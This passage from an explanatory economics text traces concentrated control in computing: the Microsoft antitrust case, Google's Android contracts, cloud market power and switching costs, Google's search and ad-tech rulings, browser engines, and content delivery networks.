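Jackson ruled in 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law and ordered it split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications. In June 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its operating-system monopoly. The court reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, and ordered reconsideration of whether tying Internet Explorer to Windows was illegal. It also threw out the breakup order, because Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had discussed the case privately with journalists.

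The court held Microsoft liable without finding that Navigator or Java would have ended the Windows monopoly. It was enough that both were new threats that could have helped end it. The court wanted stronger proof of cause and effect before a judge broke up the company, and the Justice Department soon stopped asking for a breakup.

A judge approved most of a settlement in 2002. Microsoft had to offer the 20 largest computer makers uniform license terms and let them promote rival browsers without retaliating. It also had to disclose the Windows functions that its own browser and similar products used, and license the protocols by which Windows computers communicated with its servers. The last of these obligations expired in 2011.

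The settlement came too late to help Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999, and Internet Explorer went on to take more than 90 percent of browser use. Any benefit had to come from protecting later competitors, which is hard to measure because nobody knows what Microsoft would have done to them without the settlement.

### Cheaper computers, expensive Windows

PC makers competed intensely throughout this period, and hardware prices fell steadily. A buyer could compare two computers with the same processor and operating system and choose the cheaper one. Memory chips and disk drives also followed common standards, so computer makers could switch suppliers from one batch to the next.

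The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Microsoft didn't consider the prices of other operating systems when it set the price of Windows 98. The court also found that, just before releasing Windows 98, Microsoft raised the price manufacturers paid for Windows 95 to the same level, so that they would have no reason to keep installing the older version. An internal study found that Microsoft could charge $49 for the Windows 98 upgrade but would earn the most at $89, and it chose $89. Microsoft also charged IBM and Gateway, which had resisted some of its demands, more than it charged Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard.

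Falling hardware prices put little pressure on the price of Windows. If Windows costs $60 and the computer $1,500, doubling the price of Windows makes the computer only 4 percent more expensive. Few buyers would give up their Windows programs to avoid that increase. The court could not determine whether Microsoft charged as much as it profitably could, and it noted that a monopolist might keep prices low for a while to attract more users. Microsoft also gave discounts to manufacturers that accepted its conditions, giving up some of its monopoly profit for control over them.

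The other layers eventually became less competitive despite common standards. Several memory makers later admitted fixing prices between 1999 and 2002, and mergers eventually left three firms with most memory sales and three with nearly all disk-drive sales. But buyers could still replace one firm's parts with another's, which they could never do with Windows.

### Android's open code and licensed apps

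Android, the smartphone operating system that Google acquired in 2005, is a useful second case because Google publishes its source code. Anyone may copy the code, change it and put the modified version, called a fork, on a phone, without needing a clean room. If Microsoft's power had come only from owning its code, Google should have had much less power.

The published code covers the basic functions of a phone but leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store, from which most users outside China get their other apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) describes the contracts a manufacturer had to sign to obtain them:

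- To install the Play Store, it also had to install Google's search app and, from 2012, the Chrome browser.
- To install the Play Store or the search app, it had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved, even a device with no Google apps on it.

Google also shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and network operators that agreed not to install a competing search service.

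The second contract term made it very hard for a fork to find a manufacturer. A company that sold ten million phones with Google's apps would have had to risk all those sales to sell a hundred thousand phones with a fork. When Amazon sought manufacturers for its fork, Fire OS, six of the largest refused, telling Amazon they were concerned that making Fire OS devices would clearly breach their agreements with Google.

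Google also made some of the functions that developers used available only in its proprietary software. The gap between that software and the published code grew throughout the period the European Commission investigated, and apps that relied on Google's functions needed further work to run properly on a fork.

Google argued that incompatible versions would damage Android for everyone, and that promoting its search app and browser paid for an operating system it gave away. Manufacturers could install competing apps next to Google's, and users could download others. The Commission accepted that Google could set compatibility rules for devices carrying its own apps, but objected to Google applying them to devices without those apps. The EU's General Court, which heard Google's first challenge, found that few people downloaded competing search apps. The revenue-sharing agreements had also ruled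 out installing them on more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area between 2011 and 2016.

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. In 2022 the General Court annulled the part of the decision that treated some of the revenue-sharing agreements as illegal in themselves, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal. The court said in a press release, *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), that in this case the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the restrictions.

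The ruling leaves open whether Fire OS would have succeeded if manufacturers had been free to use it. The General Court acknowledged that it could have failed for other reasons, and Google argued that the lack of the Play Store was one. In China, where Google's app store isn't available, many manufacturers have sold Android phones successfully with other stores. Outside China, Huawei's phone sales fell sharply after American trade restrictions cut its new models off from Google's apps in 2019, although it still had Android's published code. Huawei faced other restrictions too, but the comparison suggests that the apps gave Google more control than the operating system's code did.

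### Whether phones and the web ended Microsoft's control

One objection to the Microsoft case is that it was unnecessary, because phones and the web overcame the Windows monopoly without a breakup. Jackson had already written that software leaders often lose their position when a new technology makes the old category of product less important, but he thought any such change was still several years away.

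The objection is largely right about what people use, since phones and websites now do much of what once required a Windows program, and a developer can reach most of the public without writing for Windows. But Microsoft kept most of its position on the PC. In 2025 Windows ran on roughly 70 percent of the world's desktop and laptop computers, as measured by web traffic. That October, Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10, though many working PCs did not meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11.

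The antitrust case's contribution is harder to judge. The settlement limited what Microsoft could do to web companies such as Google while they were growing. Bresnahan and colleagues instead emphasize Microsoft's internal organization. The company built a separate internet group of more than 4,000 people, then put it back under the Windows business after the two came into conflict, much as IBM had done with its PC division. Both explanations fit Microsoft's small role in later internet services, and the history doesn't show which mattered more.

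The change still left phones with few operating systems. In July 2018 the Commission estimated that about 80 percent of smart mobile devices ran Android. In 2025 Android had a little over 70 percent of smartphone web traffic, and Apple's iOS had nearly all the rest. Microsoft tried to become a third supplier, paid some developers to write for its Windows phones, and bought Nokia's phone business in 2014. But the phones never had enough apps to attract many users, which gave developers little reason to write the missing ones. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly the cost of the Nokia purchase.

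## Cloud computing: shared software and a few owners of infrastructure

Many of the websites and phone apps that made people less dependent on Windows run on rented computers. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft and Google later built competing services, Azure and Google Cloud. A start-up could pay a few dollars for an afternoon's computing instead of buying servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product.

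Cloud providers sell two main kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processing, storage and networking, and installs its own software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs some of the software, such as a database that it backs up and repairs.

Many of the parts look interchangeable. All three companies offer machines with Intel and AMD processors that can run Linux, a free operating system. Customers can install open-source databases, whose code anyone may copy and change. They can also package a program with its supporting files in a container, so that it runs the same way on different machines. A customer that used only these parts could replace AWS with Azure much as an office could replace an IBM PC with a Compaq.

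Cloud customers often use services that only one provider offers. AWS's database DynamoDB, for example, has its own set of calls, so a program written for it needs changes to work with Microsoft's or Google's equivalent. Each provider also has its own system for controlling which employees and programs may read which files.

### Why a few companies own the data centres

*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), attributes the difficulty of entering the market partly to the cost of data centres, networks and servers, most of which a provider can't recover if it leaves. According to Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026), Amazon expected to invest $200 billion in 2026, up from nearly $132 billion the year before, and Google planned to invest at least $175 billion. Both later raised those figures. Some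 of this spending is an endogenous sunk cost, because the companies choose to spend more to attract customers.

Large providers also have lower average costs, partly because of load diversity, as in electricity. A shop's website and a bank's overnight accounting can use the same machines at different hours. This saving levels off as a provider grows, but savings from purchasing and design can continue for longer. If a custom processor costs $100 million to design, the design cost per processor is $100 for a provider that installs a million of them and $5,000 for one that installs 20,000.

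The large providers also benefit from the range of services they sell. AWS has more than 200, and a customer can add one without setting up new billing or permissions or making another copy of its data. A specialist with a better database has to persuade the customer that the improvement is worth taking on a second supplier. Many specialists also run their products on infrastructure they rent from the large providers, so the CMA considered them only a limited constraint on those providers.

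Discounts for committed spending are a less certain cause. Suppose a company uses $10 million of AWS services a year at list prices and gets 10 percent off by promising to spend $9 million a year for three years. If it moves a fifth of its work to a rival in the first year, its discounted use falls to $7.2 million, but it still owes $9 million. As with Microsoft's per-processor licenses, the customer would save nothing by switching even if the rival were free. But if the company's needs grow by 30 percent, rivals can compete for the extra work, which the commitment doesn't cover. UK spending on cloud services had been growing at nearly that rate since 2020. The CMA found that rivals could compete profitably against these agreements and that, in their current form, the agreements did not harm competition.

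### Market shares in late 2026

TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated worldwide revenue at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. This includes IaaS, PaaS and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer, but not finished applications such as online word processors. The 2025 figures in this table come from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

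| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| All three (rounded separately in 2025) | 63% | 61% |

The three companies also held 61 percent in 2023, when the market was well under half the size. Omdia estimated AWS's share at 32 percent at the end of 2025, several points more than Synergy did around that time. The three companies' combined share is higher in public cloud services alone, where Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) puts it at 67 percent.

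Several newcomers have grown quickly by selling computing for AI, which now makes up about a third of the cloud market. According to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), Elon Musk's SpaceX/xAI had 3 percent of the market in the third quarter, and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, had 2 percent. The AI developer Anthropic also had 2 percent, but it rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so a company can gain market share without owning the data centres it uses.

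How concentrated the cloud market appears depends on how it is defined. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates 1,410 for cloud platforms, below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Even at 30 percent each, those two alone would contribute 1,800 to the index.

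### The cost of moving a petabyte

Providers usually let customers bring data in free but charge an egress fee to take it out. For years, AWS's list price for sending data from its main American and European data centres to the internet has been 9 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes in a month, 8.5 cents for the next 40, 7 cents for the next 100 and 5 cents beyond that. A company that moved out one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in a month would pay $53,800, about what AWS charges to store the same data for two and a half months.

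Departing customers can now usually avoid the charge. All three companies announced conditional waivers in 2024. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes more generous terms that AWS and Microsoft have since offered in the UK. Customers there have at least 180 days to move their data for free, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and they qualify even if they move only one service.

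The software is harder to move. Suppose the company's programs depend on DynamoDB and several other AWS services, and rewriting and testing them would take six engineers nine months. At $15,000 per engineer per month, that would cost $810,000, about fifteen times the egress fee. If switching to a rival saved the company $200,000 a year, it would recover the cost of moving in 4.3 years with the fee and just over 4 years without it. AI coding tools should reduce the engineering work, as the CMA expects, but even if they halved it, the rewriting would cost more than seven times as much as the egress fee.

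The waiver helps companies more if they have simpler software and a lot of data. A company that stores an archive of video files may have to rewrite almost no code, so the waiver removes most of the cost of leaving.

Waiving transfer fees for departing customers does little for companies that use several cloud providers at once. A company that keeps its data at AWS but sends 100 terabytes a month to an analysis service at Google would pay $7,800 a month at list prices. AWS and Microsoft have promised to charge UK customers no more than cost for such transfers. They are also building direct links between their data centres and those of competitors, and AWS's version has a free tier. These changes may matter more than the waiver, because a company can try a competitor's service without first deciding to leave.

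### Selling open-source databases as a service

Open-source software let cloud providers sell products that other companies had largely developed. Elastic led the development of Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of text and records. MongoDB and Redis each led work on a database of the same name. All three companies gave away their basic code and earned money from support, additional features and hosting. AWS sold its own hosting for the free versions of Elasticsearch and Redis, charging customers for the machines and upkeep, and did not have to pay the developers.

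MongoDB changed its license in October 2018, before AWS had a comparable service. Under the new terms, anyone who sold the database as a service had to publish the code of everything used to run that service, including backup and monitoring tools. A large cloud provider was unlikely to accept this. In January 2019, AWS introduced DocumentDB, its own database, which accepted many of MongoDB's commands. Like the clean-room copies of IBM's BIOS, it reproduced an interface without using the protected code.

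MongoDB did well anyway. By 2025, its hosting service, Atlas, brought in more than 70 percent of its revenue. But Atlas runs on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so MongoDB pays the companies it competes with.

Elastic restricted its license in January 2021, after years of disputes with AWS that included a trademark lawsuit. AWS took the last version released under the old license and developed it separately, as a fork called OpenSearch. Redis restricted its license in March 2024, and within about a week some of its former contributors had started a fork called Valkey, with support from AWS, Google and Oracle. AWS later priced its Valkey service 20 to 33 percent below its Redis service. Both forks now belong to foundations under the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

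The forks kept the software available on open terms to everyone, including small hosting companies and customers with their own servers. They probably also influenced the decisions by Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025 to offer their code under a recognized open-source license again. In Baldwin's terms, none of these databases was a strategic bottleneck, because well-funded competitors could legally copy either the code or the interface. The large cloud providers could pay engineers to maintain a fork and already had customers to sell it to. A company that disliked Redis's new terms could switch to Valkey with little work, but it still needed servers to run Valkey on.

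### What Kubernetes made portable

A large application may consist of hundreds of containers on dozens of machines. Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014, decides which machine each container runs on, restarts those that fail and adds copies when demand rises. Google was far behind AWS in cloud services, so it had good reason to make switching providers easier. AWS introduced a managed version of Kubernetes in 2018, when many of its customers were already running the software themselves.

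Kubernetes runs an application from a written description, such as "run six copies of this container and replace any that fail", and an engineer can use much the same description at AWS, Azure or a company's own data centre. But the application may still depend on a provider's database, storage and permission system. For example, a program written for Amazon's DynamoDB would have to be changed to work with Google's database, even though Kubernetes can start its container at Google.

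The CMA found that less than 1 percent of customers switched providers each year, even though Kubernetes was by then more than a decade old. Kubernetes may have had more effect than this figure suggests, since a customer that could easily leave might get a better price just by threatening to. It has also helped new providers such as CoreWeave, which built its service around Kubernetes, so customers could bring their containers without learning an entirely new system. Kubernetes seems to have made it easier to move applications and somewhat easier for new providers to enter the market, without taking much control from the companies that own the infrastructure.

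### The UK inquiry

The CMA concluded in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power and had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Customers, particularly large ones, more often used more than one provider than switched, but even large customers generally spent most of their money with one. The CMA attributed this to egress fees, differences between the providers' features and interfaces, delays in communication between clouds, and staff skills that didn't transfer.

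The CMA calculated that UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 percent above those in a competitive market, but it did not estimate how much they were in fact overpaying. Prices had risen for some services and fallen for others, and customers told the CMA that they valued the providers' quality and innovation.

The inquiry also found that Microsoft was using its older software to gain an advantage in the cloud. Many companies depend on Windows Server, an operating system for servers, or on the database SQL Server. AWS and Google have to pay Microsoft when customers run these products on their clouds, and for some products they could pay more than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. Customers also generally couldn't transfer licenses they already owned to AWS or Google. This looks more like an ordinary attempt to raise rivals' costs than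 the "potential competition" exception. The rivals it harmed most directly, Amazon and Google, were two of the largest companies in the world, so fairer licensing might help them without doing much for smaller providers.

AWS and Microsoft disputed the case for intervention. Microsoft has complained that regulators ignore Google's growth, and worldwide figures give this some support. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although that includes sales of chips to other data-centre operators. In the UK and the European Economic Area, however, Google had only 5 to 10 percent of the IaaS market and 5 to 10 percent of the PaaS market in 2024.

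### What regulators have done since

The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on them. In March 2026 the board chose to negotiate with both companies instead, and obtained the promises on egress fees and direct links. It saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software in May.

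In October the CMA proposed strategic market status for that software, including Windows Server and SQL Server. The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) notes that the regulator did not expect cloud migration or AI to erode Microsoft's market power within five years. A final decision is due by February 2027. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* quotes Microsoft's reply that all its products are "open and interoperable". Microsoft also welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud services did not justify designation. The CMA, however, said it would keep a full cloud investigation under review, and that both companies still had work to do on permissions across clouds and on moving applications designed to be portable.

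The European Union acted earlier on switching through its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* quotes the act's rule that switching charges may not exceed the provider's direct costs. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching, though they may still recover the cost of transfers between clouds that a customer uses side by side. Customers can generally start a move with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete its part within 30 days. Infrastructure providers must help customers achieve comparable results elsewhere, while providers of other services must offer open interfaces and export data in usable formats. The act doesn't require one provider's proprietary database to run programs written for another's, so the customer in the earlier example could still face the $810,000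 rewriting bill.

The Commission is also considering whether to regulate AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms may treat the businesses that depend on them. In November 2025 it opened an investigation into each service and a third into whether the act suits cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, even though neither met the act's numerical thresholds.

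The Commission gave AI more weight than the UK's CMA had. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider, but expected that to change. A year later, the Commission considered Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in cloud purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'* reports AWS's reply that customers had more choice and lower prices than ever, and that the Data Act already regulated the industry.

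On November 30, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that two unnamed people expected the Commission to confirm both designations within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply.

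## The commercial web: open protocols and concentrated search, advertising and browsers

In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, put its web software in the public domain. Servers and browsers from different makers could work together if they followed the same three standards: URLs for page addresses, HTML for describing what is on a page, and HTTP for requesting and sending pages.

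These standards have lasted well. Many pages from the 1990s still open in a current browser, and a bakery's website works the same way as Amazon's. But someone who has never heard of the bakery needs something besides these standards to find its website.

### What the standards left out

HTTP can fetch a page only if the browser already has its address. It also handles each request separately, without linking it to earlier requests from the same visitor. In 1994 Netscape added the cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser so it can recognize the visitor later. HTTP's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but they never defined how a browser should pay, and they included nothing for advertising.

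Companies filled these gaps with their own services. Card networks and PayPal handled payments, and many sites now let visitors sign in with a Google, Apple or Facebook account. OpenID Connect, an open standard for signing in, lets any company vouch for a user. But a site has little reason to add a sign-in button for a company that few of its visitors use, so the same few companies appear nearly everywhere.

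Search and advertising grew into much larger businesses than sign-in services, largely because advertising could pay for search.

### Why search favors the largest engine

A search engine first sends out a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. The search engine then indexes those pages and, when someone types a query, ranks the ones that match. The open standards mainly help with crawling, because most sites let anyone copy their pages, while having many users helps with almost everything else.

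A search index costs about the same to maintain however many people use it. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year, and each query brings in 2 cents of advertising revenue. An engine that answers 900 billion queries a year spends about 6 percent of its revenue on the index, while an engine that answers 100 billion spends half.

Users also improve the ranking by clicking on results. Suppose 60 percent of the people who search for a rare phrase prefer page A to page B, and each clicks on the one they prefer. Page A has a 63 percent chance of leading in clicks after 10 searches, and about a 97 percent chance after 90. A large search engine and a small one both get plenty of clicks for a common query such as "weather", so the larger engine's advantage is mostly in unusual queries.

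In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its American rivals combined. He cited an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Ninety-three percent of these phrases appeared only on Google.

Advertisers add a network effect, because they bid for places next to the results and more of them bid where more people search. If ten plumbers bid to appear beside "burst pipe", the winner has to pay nearly as much as the next plumber would, but if only two bid, the winner may pay very little. A larger engine can therefore earn more from the same query.

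### Paying to be the default

Most people use whichever search engine their phone or browser came with. Google has supplied search for Apple's Safari browser since 2002 and has shared advertising revenue with Apple since 2005. It made similar agreements with Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, and with Android phone makers and wireless carriers. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion under these contracts, almost four times its other search-specific costs combined. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022.

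A smaller search company has trouble matching such payments even if it is willing to make no profit. Suppose Google earns $40 a year from searches on each iPhone and gives Apple 36 percent, or $14.40. Suppose also that a rival with fewer advertisers would earn $25 a year from each person who used it, but that half of iPhone owners would change the default back to Google. The rival would then average $12.50 per phone, so even if it gave Apple all of that revenue, Apple would receive $1.90 less per phone than it gets from Google.

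Payments for default placement resemble an endogenous sunk cost in that a firm gains more from them as the market grows, but they don't improve the product. A rival that matched Google's research would still have to pay for a way to reach users.

About half of American searches went through the phones, browsers and other access points these contracts covered. Another fifth went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded.

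### The search ruling and the appeal

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), he based the ruling on Google's exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. Google's share of American searches had risen from about 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, when Bing had about 6 percent. On mobile devices, Google's share had reached 94.9 percent. Mehta also found that Google could raise the price of text advertisements without worrying about competitors, much as Microsoft had set the price of Windows.

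In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell Chrome or Android. He banned exclusive distribution contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, and later limited default contracts to one year. Google also has to give qualifying competitors some of its index and user-interaction data, and supply them with search results.

A ban on payments could have harmed other companies more than Google. Mozilla relied on Google for about four-fifths of its operating budget. If most iPhone owners had kept using Google anyway, Google would have kept their searches and saved the $20 billion it paid Apple. This makes Mehta's decision to allow payments easier to understand, but the decision also lets Google, the largest search engine, keep outbidding the others every year.

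The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but the most important one, data sharing, was delayed. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google still did not have to share data in May because a technical committee had not yet set license terms, privacy safeguards or criteria for which companies qualified.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least exclude AI companies from the data sharing. The federal government wants to reverse Google's permission to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. The states that also sued argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", in a brief quoted in Law360's *States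 Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court has scheduled arguments for January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

### One company on both sides of the advertising auction

Google also sells advertising space on other companies' websites. While a newspaper's web page loads, the newspaper's ad server looks for an advertisement to fill each space. It can request an auction from an exchange, where software bids on behalf of advertisers.

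Google owns a major product at each stage. Publishers use its ad server, DFP, and advertisers buy through AdWords, now called Google Ads. Its exchange, AdX, runs the auction between them and takes 20 percent of the price. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, Google got its ad server by buying DoubleClick in 2008, launched the exchange a year later and combined the two into one product in 2018.

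This is vertical integration with a built-in conflict of interest. A newspaper wants the highest price from any exchange, but the owner of its ad server earns a fee only if the winning bid comes through AdX. Google's rules for the auction affected which exchange won:

- Under "First Look", AdX could buy a space before other exchanges had a chance to bid. If AdX offered $1.60 and the publisher's minimum was $1.50, it could win even though another exchange would have paid $2.20.
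- Under "Last Look", AdX could see the best rival bid before making its own. If that bid was $2.00, an AdX buyer prepared to pay $3.00 could win with $2.01.
- Under the "Unified Pricing Rules", publishers could no longer set a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which some had done to rely less on Google.

Publishers had worked around some of this with header bidding, in which they request bids from several exchanges at once. Much of the software for it, including the widely used Prebid, is open-source. But a publisher generally needed DFP to receive real-time bids from AdX, which gave access to many advertisers who bought through AdWords. If a newspaper expected to lose $150,000 a year without those bids, a rival ad server had to be worth at least that much more than DFP in other ways.

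In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and tied its products in those markets together. She rejected the government's claim of a third monopoly, in advertiser ad networks. She did not find Google's acquisitions of the advertising companies DoubleClick and Admeld anticompetitive on their own.

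### Rules instead of a breakup

The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX, but in September 2026 she imposed rules on its conduct instead. Google must end the tie and let rival ad servers receive AdX bids on the same terms as DFP. It may not use the three auction rules for indirect transactions, and publishers may export their data. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) adds that AdWords may not favor Google's own advertising tools when it bids.

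The government's expert estimated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, near what its rivals charge. A publisher that sells $1 million of advertising through AdX would keep about $34,000 more.

Brinkema applied the strict standard of proof for breakups that the appeals court set in the Microsoft case. Lawful advantages, including the advertisers that AdWords attracted, had also contributed to Google's position. She wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a sale, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

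The 1984 breakup of AT&T removed the local companies' motive for favoring one long-distance carrier. Google still has a reason to favor its ad exchange, AdX, so a court-appointed monitor will have to examine Google's code and documents for signs that it does. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies. According to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026), the European Commission, which had fined Google over much the same conduct, believed that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem.

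The American remedies are due to last six years rather than the 15 the government wanted, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. They take effect 60 days after the final judgment, and in mid-November the parties were still working through its terms. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*, says the parties disagreed mainly about how quickly Google had to comply and who would monitor it. Google plans to appeal.

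### The same engine in most browsers

A browser's engine turns HTML and other code into the page a reader sees. Anyone may write one, because the standards are public. Chrome's engine, Blink, is also open source, as part of the Chromium project. Microsoft, Opera, Samsung and Brave use Blink in their browsers.

In 2025, browsers based on Chromium accounted for about three-quarters of the world's web traffic, most of it from Chrome. Apple's engine, WebKit, accounted for most of the rest, and Firefox's engine for only 2 or 3 percent. Apple requires every browser on the iPhone to use WebKit, except where the law now requires it to allow others, as in the European Union. That restriction probably accounts for some of WebKit's share, so lifting it could make browser engines less diverse.

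Even Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, announced in 2018 that it would replace its own browser engine with the one in Chromium, a competitor's project. Many developers tested their sites mainly in Chrome, so some sites didn't work properly in Microsoft's browser. Anyone could still legally enter the market, but the standards had become so large that writing a complete engine took hundreds of engineers.

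Google said it made about 94 percent of the code changes to Chromium in 2024. Other companies can change their own copies, but they may have to repair any change Google doesn't adopt whenever Google updates the shared code. For instance, when Google replaced Chrome's interface for extensions, some of the strongest ad blockers stopped working. Google said the new interface was safer and faster. Companies that wanted to keep the old one in their own Chromium browsers would have to maintain it themselves.

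Chrome's position also affects advertisers. In 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting third-party cookies, which let advertising companies track people across sites. Advertising companies spent years preparing for the change before Google abandoned it. Safari and Firefox had already restricted such cookies, but the industry depended much more on Chrome.

### Hosting and content delivery

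A site's owner can run a server at home, but most rent one. Many also use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of pages in many cities so they load faster, and blocks attempts to overwhelm the site with traffic. These services are cheaper to provide on a large scale, for some of the same reasons as cloud computing.

In 2020 Aqsa Kashaf, Vyas Sekar and Yuvraj Agarwal of Carnegie Mellon University studied 100,000 of the most popular websites. They looked at outside providers of three services: content delivery, the domain name system (DNS), which converts a site's name into a numerical address, and the certificates that let browsers check a site's identity. They found that 89 percent of the sites depended critically on at least one outside provider, meaning that provider's failure could disrupt them. The three largest providers of a given service could affect 50 to 70 percent of the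 sites.

More recently, surveys have found that about a fifth of all websites use services from one company, Cloudflare. These counts weight a tiny blog the same as a bank, so they are a poor guide to how much activity depends on a provider.

Failures in late 2025 showed how much other online services depended on Amazon and Cloudflare. On October 20, a fault in Amazon's automatic system for updating DNS records left its DynamoDB database without a working address in northern Virginia. Other Amazon services relied on DynamoDB, and the disruption spread to Snapchat, Signal and many others, lasting about 15 hours. On November 18, a file that Cloudflare used to identify automated traffic doubled in size and crashed the software reading it. The failure affected ChatGPT and X, among other services, and Cloudflare took nearly six hours to recover fully.

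These companies had plenty of spare machines, but the machines shared the same software and instructions. Concentration didn't necessarily make any one site less reliable. If 1,000 sites each fail for six hours a year at different times, a reader can usually go to another site. If all 1,000 use the same provider, they may be just as reliable on average but fail together.

Dependence of this kind doesn't always amount to concentrated control. A site with simple needs can replace its content delivery network fairly easily, which limits what the network can charge. During the November failure, though, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a service that had also failed.

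### What standards can do

Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has helped define the web's standards since the late 1990s, argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) that decentralized standards may be necessary to avoid centralization but are not sufficient. He defines centralization, much like concentrated control, as a state in which one entity or a small group can observe, control or collect rent from an internet function.

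He gives several reasons. Companies can ignore a standard, or use it without connecting to anyone else. XMPP, for example, is an open chat standard that lets users of different services talk to each other, but many of the largest services that adopted it did not allow this. Decentralized systems also often need many parties to agree before they can add a feature, whereas a company that controls the whole system can add it alone. And decentralizing one part of a system may only move control to another part. Email has an open standard, but the work of fighting spam pushes people toward large providers.

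Nottingham doesn't think centralization is always bad. Some functions need a single authority, such as ensuring that no two sites have the same domain name. A content delivery network can also serve pages for a fraction of what it would cost their owners.

He mostly advises standards bodies to make switching easier, by writing standards complete enough that one product can replace another and simple enough for several groups to implement. Browsers show how hard it is to do both. He also recommends standards for functions that are now proprietary, such as chat, particularly where a law could require companies to use those standards.

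Encryption is one of his examples of a technical measure that worked. Network operators could once read and alter web pages on their way to a reader. After encrypted connections became common, an intermediary needed the cooperation of either the site or the reader to do this. But a site that uses a content delivery network normally gives that cooperation, so the delivery network can often read the traffic. Encryption therefore took power from network operators, which nobody had chosen, but did much less to limit the content delivery networks that millions of site owners had adopted.

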